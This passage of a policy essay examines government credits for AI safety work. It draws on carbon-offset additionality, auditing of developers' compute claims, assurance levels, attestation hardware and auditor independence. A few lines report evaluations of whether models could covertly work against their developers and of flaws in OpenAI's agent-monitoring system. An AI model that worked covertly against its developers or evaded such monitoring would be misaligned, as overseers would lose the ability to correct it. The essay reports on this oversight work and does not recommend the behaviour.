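| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, an industrial waste gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power | No statistically significant reduction |
| Improved forest management | No statistically significant reduction |

Approved outside auditors had checked the claims before the programmes issued credits. But the rules they applied often allowed credits for activities that would have happened anyway, and let project developers choose favourable data and methods. More honest audits would not have solved this, because a developer could follow the rules and still receive far too many credits.

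The 16 per cent figure reflects exaggerated results as well as a lack of additionality. A charity might distribute cookstoves only because of the offset money but overstate how often families use them. The project would then be additional, even though many of its credits were not real. The figure also covers only the kinds of project that researchers had studied, and the review found no suitable studies of waste management or carbon capture. The figure therefore does not show that 84 per cent of AI safety credits would be wasted.

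Calel and colleagues looked more directly at additionality by studying 1,346 wind farms built in India between 1992 and 2013, of which 476 had registered with the CDM. They searched for subsidised farms that were plainly better investments than unsubsidised ones, instead of estimating each farm's profits. In each comparison, both farms had to be in the same state and date from the same year, and the subsidised one had to be larger, in a windier place and closer to a grid connection.

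Offset money subsidised a 91.8-megawatt wind farm at Jangi, in Gujarat. In the same year, a company built a 7.5-megawatt farm ten miles away without any offset money, in a less windy place and three miles farther from the nearest substation. If the company thought the worse project was worth building without a subsidy, the better one would very likely have been built without one too.

The researchers found 257 subsidised farms that failed this comparison. Those farms accounted for 52 per cent of the offsets approved for Indian wind projects. The true share of wasted offsets could be higher, because the method catches only the most obvious cases. A hidden advantage of the unsubsidised farms could explain the result, but the researchers calculated that it would have to match both the farms' need for money and the CDM's decisions almost perfectly.

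The CDM did worse than a lottery would have, even though each project had gone through an Indian government authority, an accredited independent evaluator and the programme's own board. Calel and colleagues suggest that Indian officials favoured large wind farms in good locations because these contributed most to the country's development goals, while the board had limited ability to reject what governments sent it. A government that favoured impressive AI safety projects could make the same mistake. The most impressive proposals may come from developers with large safety teams, and those developers are also the most likely to do the work without a credit.

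Officials could use the researchers' method to look for credits that were obviously wasted. If a small developer with few business customers paid for a security test without a credit, a larger developer with more customers to lose would probably have done the same. This comparison would provide some evidence, and nobody would need to see the larger developer's private forecasts. But the method would work much less well than it did in India, because there are few frontier developers to compare, and their models and customers differ in more ways than wind farms do.

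Projects that destroy the gas HFC-23 scored best in the review, probably because a factory earns almost nothing from destroying it except the credit. The closest equivalents in AI are precautions that mainly protect outsiders, such as filters that block requests for help making biological weapons. Ordinary data security is more like wind power, because customers already pay for it. But Calel and colleagues also cite research showing that Chinese and Russian factories ran overtime to make more HFC-23, because the credits for destroying it were worth much more than the refrigerant they were meant to produce. A government that paid AI developers for each flaw they repaired could similarly give them a reason to release careless code and then fix it.

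Some of these problems may continue, because VoxDev reports that the Paris Agreement's trading rules, China's new offset programme and India's new carbon market all allow offsets under rules similar to the CDM's. Officials crediting AI safety work could spend far more time on each claim, since they would examine a handful of large companies rather than thousands of scattered projects. But they would have no equivalent of wind speed or distance to the grid for checking whether a company would have done the work anyway.

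### What the law already requires

A regulatory surplus test for AI needs an accurate list of legal duties, and the list is growing. The main duties as of December 2026 are below.

| Rules | Main duties on the largest developers | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose AI | Test the most capable models, reduce their most serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents | In force since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
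| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | None of its own; a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act | Published 10 July 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly similar to SB 53 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

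Illinois has also followed California, with SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says the Californian law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The report describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check their claims.

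Because these laws leave so much to the developer, it is hard to tell where compliance ends and extra work begins. SB 53 requires a developer to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but not to hire any. If a developer spends $1 million writing the required report and $10 million on the outside tests it describes, only the $1 million is clearly a compliance cost in California. The EU Act requires the developer to test its most capable models, so much of the $10 million could be a compliance cost there.

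SB 53 also turns some voluntary promises into legal duties, since a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. Suppose one developer promises monthly security tests and another promises an annual one. If both test monthly, a strict regulatory surplus test would credit none of the first developer's tests and eleven of the second's twelve. Developers would have a reason to promise as little as possible. To avoid this, a credit scheme would have to compare a developer's work with the minimum legally required of everyone, and ignore duties the developer created for itself.

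The EU code raises a similar difficulty. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must still comply with the Act in some other way. A credit for following the code would therefore mostly reward legal compliance, although a developer could earn credit for precautions that go beyond what the Act requires.

An American government would also have to decide whether to treat tests required by European law as work that would have happened anyway. A developer that sells the same model in California and France may do all its testing because of EU rules. If American officials considered only American law, they would give credit for work the developer was already doing for Europe. Considering European law too would avoid this, but a developer that sold only in the United States could then earn credit for tests that earned the other developer none. That difference is politically awkward,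 but it follows from the purpose of the credit, because the American-only developer might not have run the tests otherwise.

A scheme may need to stop paying for safety work before the law requiring that work takes effect. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, more than a year before its start date of 1 January 2027. A developer that spent 2026 preparing for the Act was doing work it would soon have to do anyway, but a scheme that paid until the start date would have counted that work as extra. Officials could instead refuse new claims from the day a law passes, with an exception for developers that go further or finish much earlier than the law requires.

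California's new audit laws reward verified compliance more than safety work that goes beyond the law. The audits they cover examine the controls that developers need to comply with state law, so most of what the auditor checks would fail a regulatory surplus test. In a lawsuit, an audit doesn't clearly help a developer whose safeguards far exceed the legal requirements more than it helps one that barely complies.

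These audits could still improve safety. Because they are voluntary, an audit may count as extra safety work even if the controls it checks are already required, and it may reveal that the developer was not complying. According to Mondaq's commentary, the report must also cover whether the developer followed its own internal safety standards, which may go further than the law. If auditors listed the required and voluntary controls separately, officials could use the same report to judge a claim for a credit.

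### Whether early movers should keep their credit

A voluntary precaution may become compulsory after a developer has paid for it. Suppose a developer spends $30 million on a secure facility for its model weights, and the government promises a 25 per cent credit in three annual payments of $2.5 million. If a law starts requiring such facilities after the first payment, the developer would lose the remaining $5 million under a strict regulatory surplus test.

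Developers would anticipate this. If they thought there was an even chance of such a law, the promised $7.5 million would be worth $5 million to them on average, before discounting. The 25 per cent credit would then provide the same incentive as a guaranteed credit of about 17 per cent. A developer that had built the facility would also have a financial reason to lobby against the law, or to delay it until it had received the final payment. That would be a bad result, because Arbel defends the policy partly on the ground that it could produce the methods a later law would require.

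Continuing the payments would solve this problem, but the government would then be paying one developer for a facility that rival developers had to build at their own expense. This is easier to defend for a one-off investment than for annual running costs. The developer built the facility while it was still voluntary, and the later law does not change why it did so. Once the law applies, however, the developer would have to keep running the facility even without a credit, so paying its running costs would not lead to any extra safety work.

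Developers that did safety work before any credit existed have a weaker claim to payment than those that add it later, but more reason to call the scheme unfair. If one developer already spends $130 million a year on safety when the scheme begins, and a rival of the same size spends $20 million, the rival can add $40 million of basic precautions, collect $10 million and still spend less than half as much as the first developer. The first developer gets nothing for the same precautions because it bought them years ago. On a strict view of additionality this is correct, because no payment can change what the first developer already did. But if developers expect a credit to arrive soon, the same rule gives them a reason to postpone safety work and keep their baselines low.

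Officials could reduce that temptation by taking the first baseline from a year before anyone had seriously proposed the credit, which for the American tax proposal would be 2024 or earlier. Developers would then earn some credit for work they started while Congress was still debating. But a safety budget from 2024 would be difficult to reconstruct, and an older baseline would make the credit pay for more of the ordinary growth in safety spending.

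Early movers could receive other advantages that do not depend on additionality. A government buying software, for example, is paying for the quality of the product, so it has good reason to prefer a safer one whether or not the maker needed a reward to build it. An early mover would benefit for as long as its product remained safer than its competitors' products.

Carbon markets show why governments should be careful about carrying old credits into a new scheme. Calel and colleagues note that the international climate agreement of November 2021 promised to transfer offsets worth an estimated 3 billion tonnes from the CDM to its successor, even though many of them may represent no real reduction. An AI safety scheme could honour its existing promises without repeating this if it finished paying for the secure facility on the original schedule but refused to let the developer count the facility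 towards any new credit. It would need to announce that rule before developers started building, since a promise made afterwards could not have influenced their decision.

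## Who checks the claims, and what they are allowed to see

Officials need figures they can trust to decide which safety work deserves a credit, and the developer holds nearly all of them. For example, The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Sam Altman reaffirmed OpenAI's pledge to devote at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety in 2024, even though Jan Leike had said the company was not keeping that pledge. An auditor with access to OpenAI's computing records could have settled most of that disagreement.

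### Checking one claim about computing power

Suppose a developer claims that 20 per cent of its computing power went to safety research last year. The auditor first has to establish whether that means 20 per cent of all the developer's chips or only of those used for research. If half the chips serve customers and half are used for research, 20 per cent of the research chips is only 10 per cent of the total. The auditor also needs a written definition of safety research.

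The auditor next checks the developer's total computing use. The developer reports 800 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, and says safety research used 160 million of them, or 20 per cent. It could inflate that percentage by leaving out a data centre, so the auditor compares the total with chip purchases, electricity bills and invoices from cloud companies. If the auditor finds another 200 million chip-hours in the invoices, the safety share falls to 16 per cent.

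If the bills match the developer's total, the auditor can turn to the job records. The software that manages a large group of chips typically logs who started each job, how many chips it used and how long it ran, often with a project label. The auditor adds up the jobs labelled as safety research, then checks that all the jobs plus idle time come to 800 million chip-hours. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues call this kind of tracking compute accounting in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They warn that a gap in the records could mean a company is misleading its auditors, or just that it doesn't fully understand its own activities.

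The totals can match even if some of the labels are wrong, so the auditor has to look at individual jobs. A few enormous jobs may use most of the computing power. The auditor should therefore sample chip-hours rather than jobs, which makes a job that used ten times as much computing power ten times as likely to come up. For each of 200 sampled chip-hours, the auditor reads the code and the research plan, looks at the results, and asks the researchers what the job was for. If 30 of the 200 belong to ordinary product work, the developer has mislabelled about 15 per cent of its claimed safety research:

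share that went to safety research = 20% × (1 − 30/200) = 17%

Because this is a sample, the true share could plausibly be from 16 to 18 per cent. A sample four times as large would halve that range.

Interviews can reveal what the records leave out. A researcher might say that managers changed the label on a product job in December, or that the safety team could use chips only when nobody else wanted them. The auditor should choose whom to interview, since a developer could pick staff who will support its claim, and should speak to them without their managers present.

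All this would establish how much computing power went to safety research, under one definition. Officials would still have to judge whether the research was any good and whether a credit had caused it.

### Four levels of assurance

How much an auditor can check depends on access and time. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support.

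| Level | Time | What auditors can see | Reliance on company statements | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Heavy | One system and the decisions about it |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the systems' inner workings, samples of training logs, records of how the company allocates computing power, safety cases, and staff from several departments | Statements guide the work, but conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence | One or more systems and the company's wider practices |
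| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, detailed logs and training data, and any relevant decision or employee | Little, though auditors assume their monitoring tools work | The whole company |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, the chips themselves and short-notice visits to facilities | None, because auditors assume the company may be trying to deceive them | The whole company, including its hardware |

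At AAL-1 an auditor would have to take the 20 per cent claim on trust. At AAL-2 the auditor could examine the allocation records and interview staff, but might miss a data centre the developer had deliberately hidden. An AAL-3 auditor should detect any major undisclosed training run. An AAL-4 auditor would aim to catch even fairly small hidden runs by a rich company determined to cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

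The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate finding about one system can mislead people about its developer. Auditors might find that a public chatbot is well protected but miss a version with weaker safeguards that the developer built for one customer. Or they might find good security around the product but never examine the servers that hold the model weights.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organisationally out of reach for now. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. (Several of the contributors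 work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they may gain from greater demand for audits.)

The baseline, AAL-1, is too low for credits based on a developer's spending or computing power. AAL-1 auditors accept most company statements at face value, so their report would add little to the developer's own claim. A government paying for such claims would need at least AAL-2. AAL-1 could be enough for a credit based on how one system performed in a specified test, provided the auditor ran the test.

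### What secure hardware can prove

Developers worry that auditors will leak their model weights, and auditors worry that developers will see the test questions and train the model on them. A secure enclave can reduce both risks. It is a protected area of a computer that hides data even from the machine's owner. The developer loads its encrypted model into the enclave, and the auditor loads encrypted questions. A program that both sides have inspected runs the test and releases only the scores.

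The chip then issues an attestation, a statement signed with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The attestation includes a digital fingerprint of the program and can include fingerprints of the model and the questions. Changing one number in the model would change its fingerprint. Anyone who trusts the chip can therefore use this kind of audit, called an attestable audit, to confirm that the agreed program produced those scores from that model and those questions, without having to trust the people who ran the test.

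The attestation does not show that the questions were good, or that customers use the same model. The service that customers use would also have to produce attestations before an auditor could compare fingerprints. AAL-2 auditors could use a less exact method, checking whether answers from the tested model and the customers' model follow the same statistical pattern.

Chips could also sign a record of every job they run, which would make it much harder for a developer to alter its logs afterwards. But the records wouldn't show whether a job was safety research, and those from one data centre wouldn't reveal another that the developer has hidden, so the auditor would still need the invoices, the sample and the interviews. The signatures can also be trusted only if nobody has tampered with the chips, so at AAL-4 Brundage and colleagues would have auditors take some chips apart to check.

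This technology is at an early stage for frontier models. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a version using software from OpenMined and secure enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips. Brundage and colleagues say these tests covered only small systems that were not in production.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Access is of little use if an auditor has reasons not to report what it finds. The best experimental evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change these rules for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random.

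The researchers assigned auditors to those factories at random, instead of letting the factories choose, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians then repeated some of the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as back-checking. In the second year, auditors could also earn more by reporting accurately. The other factories kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (tiny airborne particles), but the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions. Some auditing firms worked under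 both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

This strongly supports Scholl's view that auditors become lenient when clients choose and pay them. But the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show that central payment would have worked without random assignment or back-checks. The factories also had good reason to respond to an honest report, because the regulator could shut them down.

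An AI audit is harder to check than a smoke reading because two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate. To check a smoke reading, a technician can measure the same chimney again with the same instrument and compare the result with a legal limit. The Gujarat method would transfer best to factual claims. For example, if an audit found that 15 per cent of the developer's computing jobs had the wrong label, a second auditor could take a fresh sample and see whether the figure was the same.

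### Who should choose and pay the auditor

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay. Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic says it is funding Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

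Accenture also helps promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, which gives it another reason to keep Anthropic happy, according to KUNC's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Among other conditions, they said an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer and should not accept payment that depends on its findings. Accenture's arrangement appears to break the first condition.

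Donors can pay for the checks instead. METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is a lot for a nonprofit, but only about a fourteenth of what Anthropic alone expects to invest in its work with Accenture. Donor funding can also raise doubts about independence. David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI, is among the critics who doubt that METR is independent, since it has links to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it.

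A pooled fund would take money from several developers, then choose and pay the auditors itself. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies. Even $10 million would pay for several AAL-2 audits at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and auditors who worked with a single company would rotate after a set period.

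The pool would stop a developer from punishing a strict auditor by withholding payment. But the developers as a group might still prefer lenient auditors, and any of them could threaten to stop contributing. Koivula and Tlaie would give civil society representatives a say in running the pool, which should help, though they also want the industry's own Frontier Model Forum to provide the initial money.

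State assignment is closest to what worked in Gujarat, particularly if the state hired auditors with a fixed levy on developers. The state could also require developers to let auditors in, which neither donors nor a voluntary fund could do. However, in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment. That can make it harder for assessors to win support inside a company for deeper changes. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, thinks strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing their models merely for show.

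Control over access matters as much as control over fees. METR acknowledges that its work with unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. A pooled fund would not remove this incentive if developers could still deny a strict auditor further access. As a partial remedy, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason. Officials could apply the same rule to credits by paying nothing for a claim that the developer would not let an auditor check.

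### The auditor clause in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed that their companies would have internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

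The auditor assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", in the wording quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is a weak test, because the company decides what it intends. For example, a filter designed to block 90 per cent of requests for help with cyberattacks is operating as intended when it lets one in ten through.

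Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. The auditor clause sets no minimum for auditors' access and does not require anyone to publish the results. A company could satisfy it with an AAL-1 audit that only its board reads. The clause could still be useful if a company has to explain to its directors why it ignored an auditor's warning, but it gives outsiders very little to rely on.

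### What Anthropic lets evaluators see

Anthropic and OpenAI had already made a stronger commitment. On 12 September, Dario Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. They could observe a model during training and ask staff about decisions as they made them, instead of receiving a finished model shortly before its release.

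For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR used a version of Anthropic's risk report that included five passages missing from the public one, a draft of the company's internal review, and written answers to more than two dozen questions. METR could therefore check Anthropic's reasoning, but mostly from documents that the company had prepared.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly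 object to a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks, in the lowest. Evaluators in the lowest tier work on narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. A reader who sees only that "independent evaluators" examined a model cannot tell which terms they worked under, so every report should state them.

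Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that the company can't make public. Anthropic wants evaluators to examine such material and publish their conclusions. METR may therefore be better placed than any earlier evaluator to check a claim about how Anthropic divides its computing power, although nobody has announced such an audit. METR's access looks close to AAL-2 and in some ways deeper, but the restriction on model architecture and Anthropic's control over the arrangement keep it below AAL-3.

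### What OpenAI has agreed to

OpenAI had already tried a short version of embedded evaluation. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors its AI agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. However, someone accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI devices never left the premises.

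The researchers found several weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the researchers could not reveal what it had removed. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this. The exercise apparently improved OpenAI's security, but outsiders have to take much of that on trust.

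On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms in detail.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | A team of six works inside OpenAI for four months and publishes two reports |
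| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a wider review of monitoring still needs agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a further eight intended for early 2027; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

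These are serious subjects, and no law forced OpenAI to open them to outsiders. But the access is not what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to, and can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) OpenAI itself says METR's assessment is narrower than the survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed.

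Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements as a first step but says none of them covers a central job of an embedded evaluator, checking whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. None is designed to establish how much of OpenAI's computing power goes to safety research, so they would not settle the dispute between Altman and Leike.

Apollo's publication terms are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The rule for interviews is stricter. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can report a refusal to confirm. This guards against mistaken gossip, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence most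 likely to contradict its records.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. Assessors should still publish what they found before the repair, since a government deciding whether to give a credit needs to know how large the improvement was.

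### Too little time to test

Most third-party evaluators still work from outside the companies, often with very little time. SecureBio agreed to five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before its public release, but received four and had to reduce the scope of its tests, according to the NPR investigation carried by KUNC. According to a standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

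Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Even AAL-1, the lowest level that Brundage and colleagues consider useful as an audit, typically takes a few weeks. Many pre-release tests may therefore fall below that level, and more money alone would not change this if developers kept the same launch dates. A credit could help by requiring a minimum testing period.

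Putting people inside a company doesn't remove the problem either. According to Mother Jones, the researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had six days on site and so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. For a claim about computing power, the auditor could limit that risk by using AI tools to sort the job records and having people examine the random sample.

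### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees also have to feel safe talking to auditors. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him verbally it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing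 its intellectual property. Wang said the dismissals would make the remaining staff afraid to speak.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what their public letter described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

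Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it kept private, and a company that lets auditors in needs rules about confidential information. Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR, but the following month OpenAI signed a new, though narrow, agreement with METR.

Whichever account is right, other employees know that three colleagues lost their jobs amid a dispute over contact with outside evaluators, and they may now say less in an interview. Developers could reassure them by stating in writing what staff may tell an auditor and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. Koivula and Tlaie propose a protected channel for assessors to report interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate. When an auditor checks the 20 per cent claim, the researcher who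 says that managers changed the labels would need similar protection.

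## What voluntary certification did in other industries

An auditor with good access can verify that a developer meets a standard, but the developer may have met it long before anyone offered a certificate. Other industries have run voluntary schemes for decades, long enough for researchers to ask whether certified firms became safer or were already safer.

### Separating selection from improvement

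Voluntary certification may attract careful firms first, because they can often meet the standard at little cost. But a firm with a poor reputation has more to gain from a certificate, so if the standard is easy to meet, the worst firms may be the keenest to apply, a problem economists call adverse selection.

A certificate is useful to a buyer even if it only identifies firms that were already safer, but a government offering a credit needs to know whether certification made firms safer.

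The table shows invented injury rates for two groups of factories, before and after one group obtained a safety certificate.

| | Injuries per 100 workers before | Injuries per 100 workers after |
|---|---|---|
| Certified factories | 4 | 3 |
| Uncertified factories | 6 | 5 |

Afterwards, the certified factories have 40 per cent fewer injuries than the others and 25 per cent fewer than they used to have. Supporters could quote either figure truthfully, yet the certificate achieved nothing, because injuries fell by just as much at the uncertified factories. A difference-in-differences study compares the two changes:

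effect = (3 − 4) − (5 − 6) = 0

This method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the certificate. That assumption would be wrong if factories applied just after hiring a better safety manager, and researchers would then mistake the manager's effect for the certificate's. It could also be wrong if factories applied after a bad year. In a discussion of government safety inspections, Levine (2012) warned that injury rates usually decline soon after a spike, whether or not the inspection did anything. Researchers can reduce such errors by matching each certified factory with a similar uncertified one, but only on characteristics they can observe. A lottery, like the one that assigned auditors in Gujarat, would be more reliable, but firms normally choose whether to join a voluntary scheme.

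### Privacy seals on websites

In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, an organisation that certified privacy practices for a fee of up to $7,999 a year. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether the seal identified trustworthy sites. He used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed any programs the site offered to look for spyware. Among about half a million popular sites, 5.4 per cent of those with a TRUSTe seal (50 of 924) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of those without one.

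The certified sites still did worse after Edelman allowed for their popularity and type. They also did worse when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which had more ways to fail the tests.

TRUSTe relied mainly on what sites reported about themselves, and reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change its practices. Some of its rules repeated duties that sites already had, such as the legal requirement to let people unsubscribe from emails.

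TRUSTe's members seem to have become less trustworthy over time. Edelman classed as untrustworthy none of the 28 members in January 1998 and 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 members in January 2006. He judged earlier members by their later behaviour. TRUSTe's founders were reputable companies, and he suggests that users who were slow to notice the change kept trusting the seal.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding. It said that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn a seal, and that every successful applicant had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both claims could be true, because a scheme that attracts bad sites and improves them slightly will still have worse members than average. Edelman's comparison shows that the seal was a poor guide for users, but it cannot show that the seal had no effect on the sites. SiteAdvisor also penalised behaviour that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such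 as sending hundreds of emails a week. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

A rival seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the rate for uncertified sites. Chance would produce three or fewer roughly 7 per cent of the time, so the evidence in the seal's favour is suggestive but weak. Careful checking also kept the scheme small. When Edelman wrote, BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 certificates. It later closed the scheme to new members.

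### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in October 1989, after accidents such as the Bhopal disaster, which killed thousands of people in India, had damaged the reputation of every chemical company. The industry's trade association required its members to participate. The programme contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies assessed their own progress, and through the 1990s the association expelled no one for failing to comply.

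King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* studied 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, using pollution reports required by federal law. It weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, as were large and well-known companies.

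Participants then improved more slowly than other companies. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own record, so the programme may not have slowed anyone down. This comparison relied only on the fairly small number of companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox found no sign with either method that Responsible Care had helped its participants improve.

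The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, so a participant could still have reported impressive progress. After 1990 the other companies improved faster than before, while the participants continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to companies outside it. If so, it did some good that a comparison between participants and non-participants would miss. Participants may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look more polluting. The study did not cover accidents or workers' injuries.

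In 2005 the programme started requiring every participant to be certified by an independent body. A comparison of 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010 found that the requirement had no statistically significant effect on accidents. Accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement, but the result is a reason not to assume that an outside auditor will fix a weak scheme.

### A workplace safety standard that seems to have worked

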